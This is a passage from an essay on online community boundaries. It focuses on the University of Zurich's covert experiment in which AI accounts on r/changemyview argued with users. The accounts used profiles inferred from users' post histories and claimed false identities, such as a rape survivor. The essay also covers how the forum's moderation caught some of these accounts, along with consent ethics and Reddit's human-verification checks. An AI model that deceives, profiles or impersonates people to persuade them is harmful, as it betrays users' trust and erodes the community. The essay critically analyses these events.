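Cox and colleagues call the evidence strong for user boundaries and moderate for resource boundaries. The gap between 79 and 8 per cent probably overstates the effect of a clear boundary, because people who already trust one another find it easier to agree on who belongs. A clear boundary may therefore be partly a result of success.

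The first principle also attracted more criticism than any other, mainly for being too rigid. Among herders in the African Sahel, for example, neighbouring groups manage some zones jointly and negotiate access to others as needed. Where rain falls in different places each year, a fixed boundary could leave a herd without grass. But several of the critics cited by Cox and colleagues also noted that flexible access differs from open access, because somebody can still refuse entry.

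### Rules and moderators as an edge

Reading an online forum does not use it up, so a forum has little reason to limit its readers. But posts can use up members' attention, moderators' time and everyone's willingness to take strangers at their word, depending on who writes them and how. Accounts are usually free, and a banned user can return under another name within minutes, so a forum relies mostly on rules, moderators and shared habits to maintain its boundary.

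Reddit consists of many forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In 2019 J. Nathan Matias published an experiment, run with the moderators of the subreddit r/science, in which software posted the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions. In those discussions, newcomers were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules and took part about 70 per cent more often on average, so stating a boundary clearly can bring people in.

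A boundary can also be too strict. In 2013 Aaron Halfaker and colleagues investigated why Wikipedia had been losing active editors since 2007. As the encyclopedia grew, its editors had adopted stricter rules and software that quickly rejected bad edits. The rules and software kept out vandals but also drove away many well-meaning newcomers. Like Törbel, Wikipedia needs people to maintain it, but it has to recruit them from among strangers.

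### The Zurich experiment

On the subreddit r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million members, people post opinions that they accept may be flawed. Others argue against these opinions, and the posters award a symbol called a delta to any comment that changes their minds. The rules forbid bots and AI-generated text that users do not disclose.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. Their draft report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

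1. A language model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the *generic* condition, the models saw only the post. In the *personalized* condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the *community-aligned* condition, the researchers used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.
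3. The models drafted 16 replies, and a further model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers said that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent and that the models therefore didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy.

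Many of the comments also misrepresented who was writing. One account described being a male survivor of statutory rape, and another wrote as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, out of a total of 1,783 according to The Decoder. Reddit had allowed the moderators to release the comments analysed. In 43 per cent of them, the AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession, a race or a history of trauma.

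The draft reports that 18 per cent of personalized comments, 17 per cent of generic ones and 9 per cent of community-aligned ones won a delta, compared with 3 per cent of comments by human users. The first two figures are too close to show that the personal data made any difference. The advantage over humans is large, but the comparison favours the AI in some ways, because the human figure includes hasty comments, whereas each AI comment was chosen from 16 candidates. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding those no longer available, which may have differed from the rest.

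The false identities make the result harder to interpret. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 65 per cent of the comments appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have. Some posters may have changed their minds because of the argument and others because they thought the commenter was a survivor, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

No user had voiced a suspicion of AI, which the researchers took as a warning. However, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), Reddit had put 21 of the researchers' 34 original accounts under a *shadow ban* within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The forum's boundary therefore stopped most of the accounts, but the other 13 were enough to run the study.

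### How the moderators, the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed their members on 26 April. In that announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had approved to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed.

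The researchers apologized for breaking the rule but thought the importance of the subject justified doing so. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them, so a study with consent could not show what a malicious user could achieve.

The ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher. It also described the risks ("trauma etc.") as minimal and the findings as too important to suppress. The researchers later decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted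 Secret AI Experiment*.

### The people deceived and the forum they used

The university's risk assessment seems to have considered only harm to individual users. The moderators had also complained that such experiments "impact communities, not just individuals".

The clearest victims are the people who argued in good faith with a deceptive account, especially those whose posting history a model had searched for personal details. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, also lists the marginalized groups that the AI impersonated. It includes the forum itself, on the grounds that the experiment undermined the forum's ability to host civil debate.

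The last charge depends on what happened to people who never encountered an AI account. The accounts posted at most about 15 of the roughly 7,000 comments made on the subreddit each day, so someone who read 100 comments at random had about a one in five chance of seeing any from these accounts. But once the news broke, every member had some reason to doubt the next stranger who described an assault, and real survivors had reason to expect disbelief. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether the forum could still serve its mission if people stopped trusting that they were talking to humans.

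One reader commented below that article that the trust had been misplaced to begin with, and another wrote that Reddit was already full of bots. They have a point, because a forum with many hidden bots is no better off for not knowing about them, but the researchers added to the problem they were warning about.

The forum's members all relied on the rule against undisclosed AI. Together they had a strong claim that others should respect it, even if no single member's claim was strong enough, so none of this requires the forum to be a victim apart from them. If the AI accounts had replied only to one another, in old discussions that nobody read, they would have broken the same rule, but the breach would seem trivial. This suggests that the rule matters because of the people who depend on it.

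Critch's measure of a breach does not capture what went wrong here. The AI comments came through the same posting form as everyone else's, so if the account system is the boundary, nothing bypassed it and infiltration was zero. Like the paramecia in Critch's example, which opened their membranes by their own decision, the forum let these accounts in, but only because its moderators did not know an AI was behind them. A rule that protects online communities would have to treat access gained by deception as unauthorized.

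### Who could have consented?

In research ethics, a community's permission does not usually replace individual consent. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences states this in its 2016 guidelines, which also accept that researchers may need a community leader's permission before they approach anyone. US rules for emergency medicine make an exception by letting researchers test a treatment without consent when patients are unconscious and treatment cannot wait, but the researchers must first consult the communities where the trial will take place and make their plans public. The Zurich researchers could not have relied on this reasoning, because they could have asked their subjects for consent.

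Individual consent can also fail to protect a group from harm. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010. Even a donor who had agreed to every use of the samples could not have consented on behalf of other members to research on their shared history.

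The moderators of r/changemyview were well placed to refuse on the forum's behalf, because enforcing its rules is their job. They seem to have had a weaker claim to agree to deception and profiling on behalf of 3.8 million people, because Reddit's members don't elect their moderators. The researchers therefore needed both the moderators' permission and some form of agreement from the members.

The researchers could have asked for consent in general terms. Another reader of Retraction Watch, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, without saying when the posts would appear. This would have kept most of the surprise. A simple vote would still bind the minority who said no. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) cites work by Juniper Lovato and colleagues on *distributed consent*, in which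 people can make their consent depend on whether others in their network also consent. For instance, someone might agree only if most regular members did. The researchers could then have limited the experiment to posts by people who had agreed.

Researchers can also hide which participants are AI without hiding the study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which everyone gave informed consent, but nobody learned whether a given partner was a person or an AI. The Zurich researchers would answer that such volunteers are on their guard. They probably are, to some extent, but people who had signed up months earlier might not be very guarded by the time an AI replied to them. Researchers in many other fields also accept some loss of realism.

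What counts as deception depends partly on the forum. On r/nosleep, another subreddit, people post horror stories in the first person, and the rules ask readers to treat them as true. A made-up account of a haunted house isn't deceptive there, because readers know the convention and choose to take part. Members of r/changemyview had not accepted a convention like this about the people arguing with them.

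### Labels and proof of personhood in 2026

Academic research is a small part of the problem. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) describes covert AI marketing on the site and reports that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day. According to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026), the site's updated AI systems also stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. These figures cover only what Reddit catches, so they can't show whether the amount it misses is rising or falling.

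In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would label permitted automated accounts "App" and ask accounts that behave like bots to prove that a human is present. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that users can do this with a passkey (a login credential stored on a device) or Apple's Face ID, and that Reddit is also considering World ID, which scans people's eyes. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the aim was to confirm there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is", as quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Anonymity matters on Reddit because people discuss assaults and illnesses there under invented names.

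These checks might not have stopped the Zurich experiment. If a researcher reviewed every comment, someone could have unlocked a phone for each account when Reddit asked. A system that allowed each person only one account would have been a bigger obstacle, because the researchers would have needed 34 people. But neither kind of check can establish who wrote a comment, since a verified human can paste in text from a chatbot.

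Reddit leaves that problem largely to its forums. Each can set its own standards for AI-written text, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. This allows for differences between forums but leaves much of the enforcement to volunteers, a burden that Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* calls unfortunate.

The law offers limited protection against undisclosed AI participants. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from passing off a bot as human to sell something or influence a vote in an election, but this would not cover a bot arguing about teachers' pay on r/changemyview. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

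Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure rules are enough, and want auditors to examine how AI systems make themselves seem credible. Their concern is reasonable for arguments that cite research selectively, since readers can't learn from a label which studies the AI left out. But a label would have dealt with the worst of what happened on r/changemyview, because few people would believe a comment about surviving rape if it were labeled as AI-written.

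### What would show damage to an online community

Digg, a would-be rival to Reddit, shut down in March 2026 because it could not control bots, according to poweredbyai.app's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements* (2026). The shutdown did not necessarily leave its users worse off. If they all found another site they liked equally well, the online community ended without lasting damage to them. If they missed Digg, their losses overlap with the loss of the site, and counting both in full would count some of the harm twice.

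A forum could also be damaged less drastically, by losing some of its ability to keep itself going. Existing members might be as content as ever while fewer newcomers stayed and nobody volunteered to moderate. The forum would then shrink as people left for ordinary reasons, even though no current member had lost anything yet.

Researchers could look for such damage by comparing r/changemyview with similar debate forums before and after April 2025. They could count returning newcomers, comments that mentioned personal experience, and accusations that another user was a bot. If personal stories fell from 30 to 20 per cent of comments on r/changemyview and from 30 to 27 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a drop of 7 percentage points. But members of the other forums read the same news, so the comparison would probably underestimate the effect. It also couldn't separate the effect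 of the experiment from that of the announcement.

Matias's method would give a clearer answer to a narrower question, which is how much suspicion of undisclosed AI accounts harms a forum. With the moderators' agreement, software could add a truthful notice to randomly chosen discussions, saying that such accounts have posted in the forum before. Researchers could then measure, without deceiving anyone, whether people told fewer personal stories or awarded fewer deltas in the discussions with the notice.
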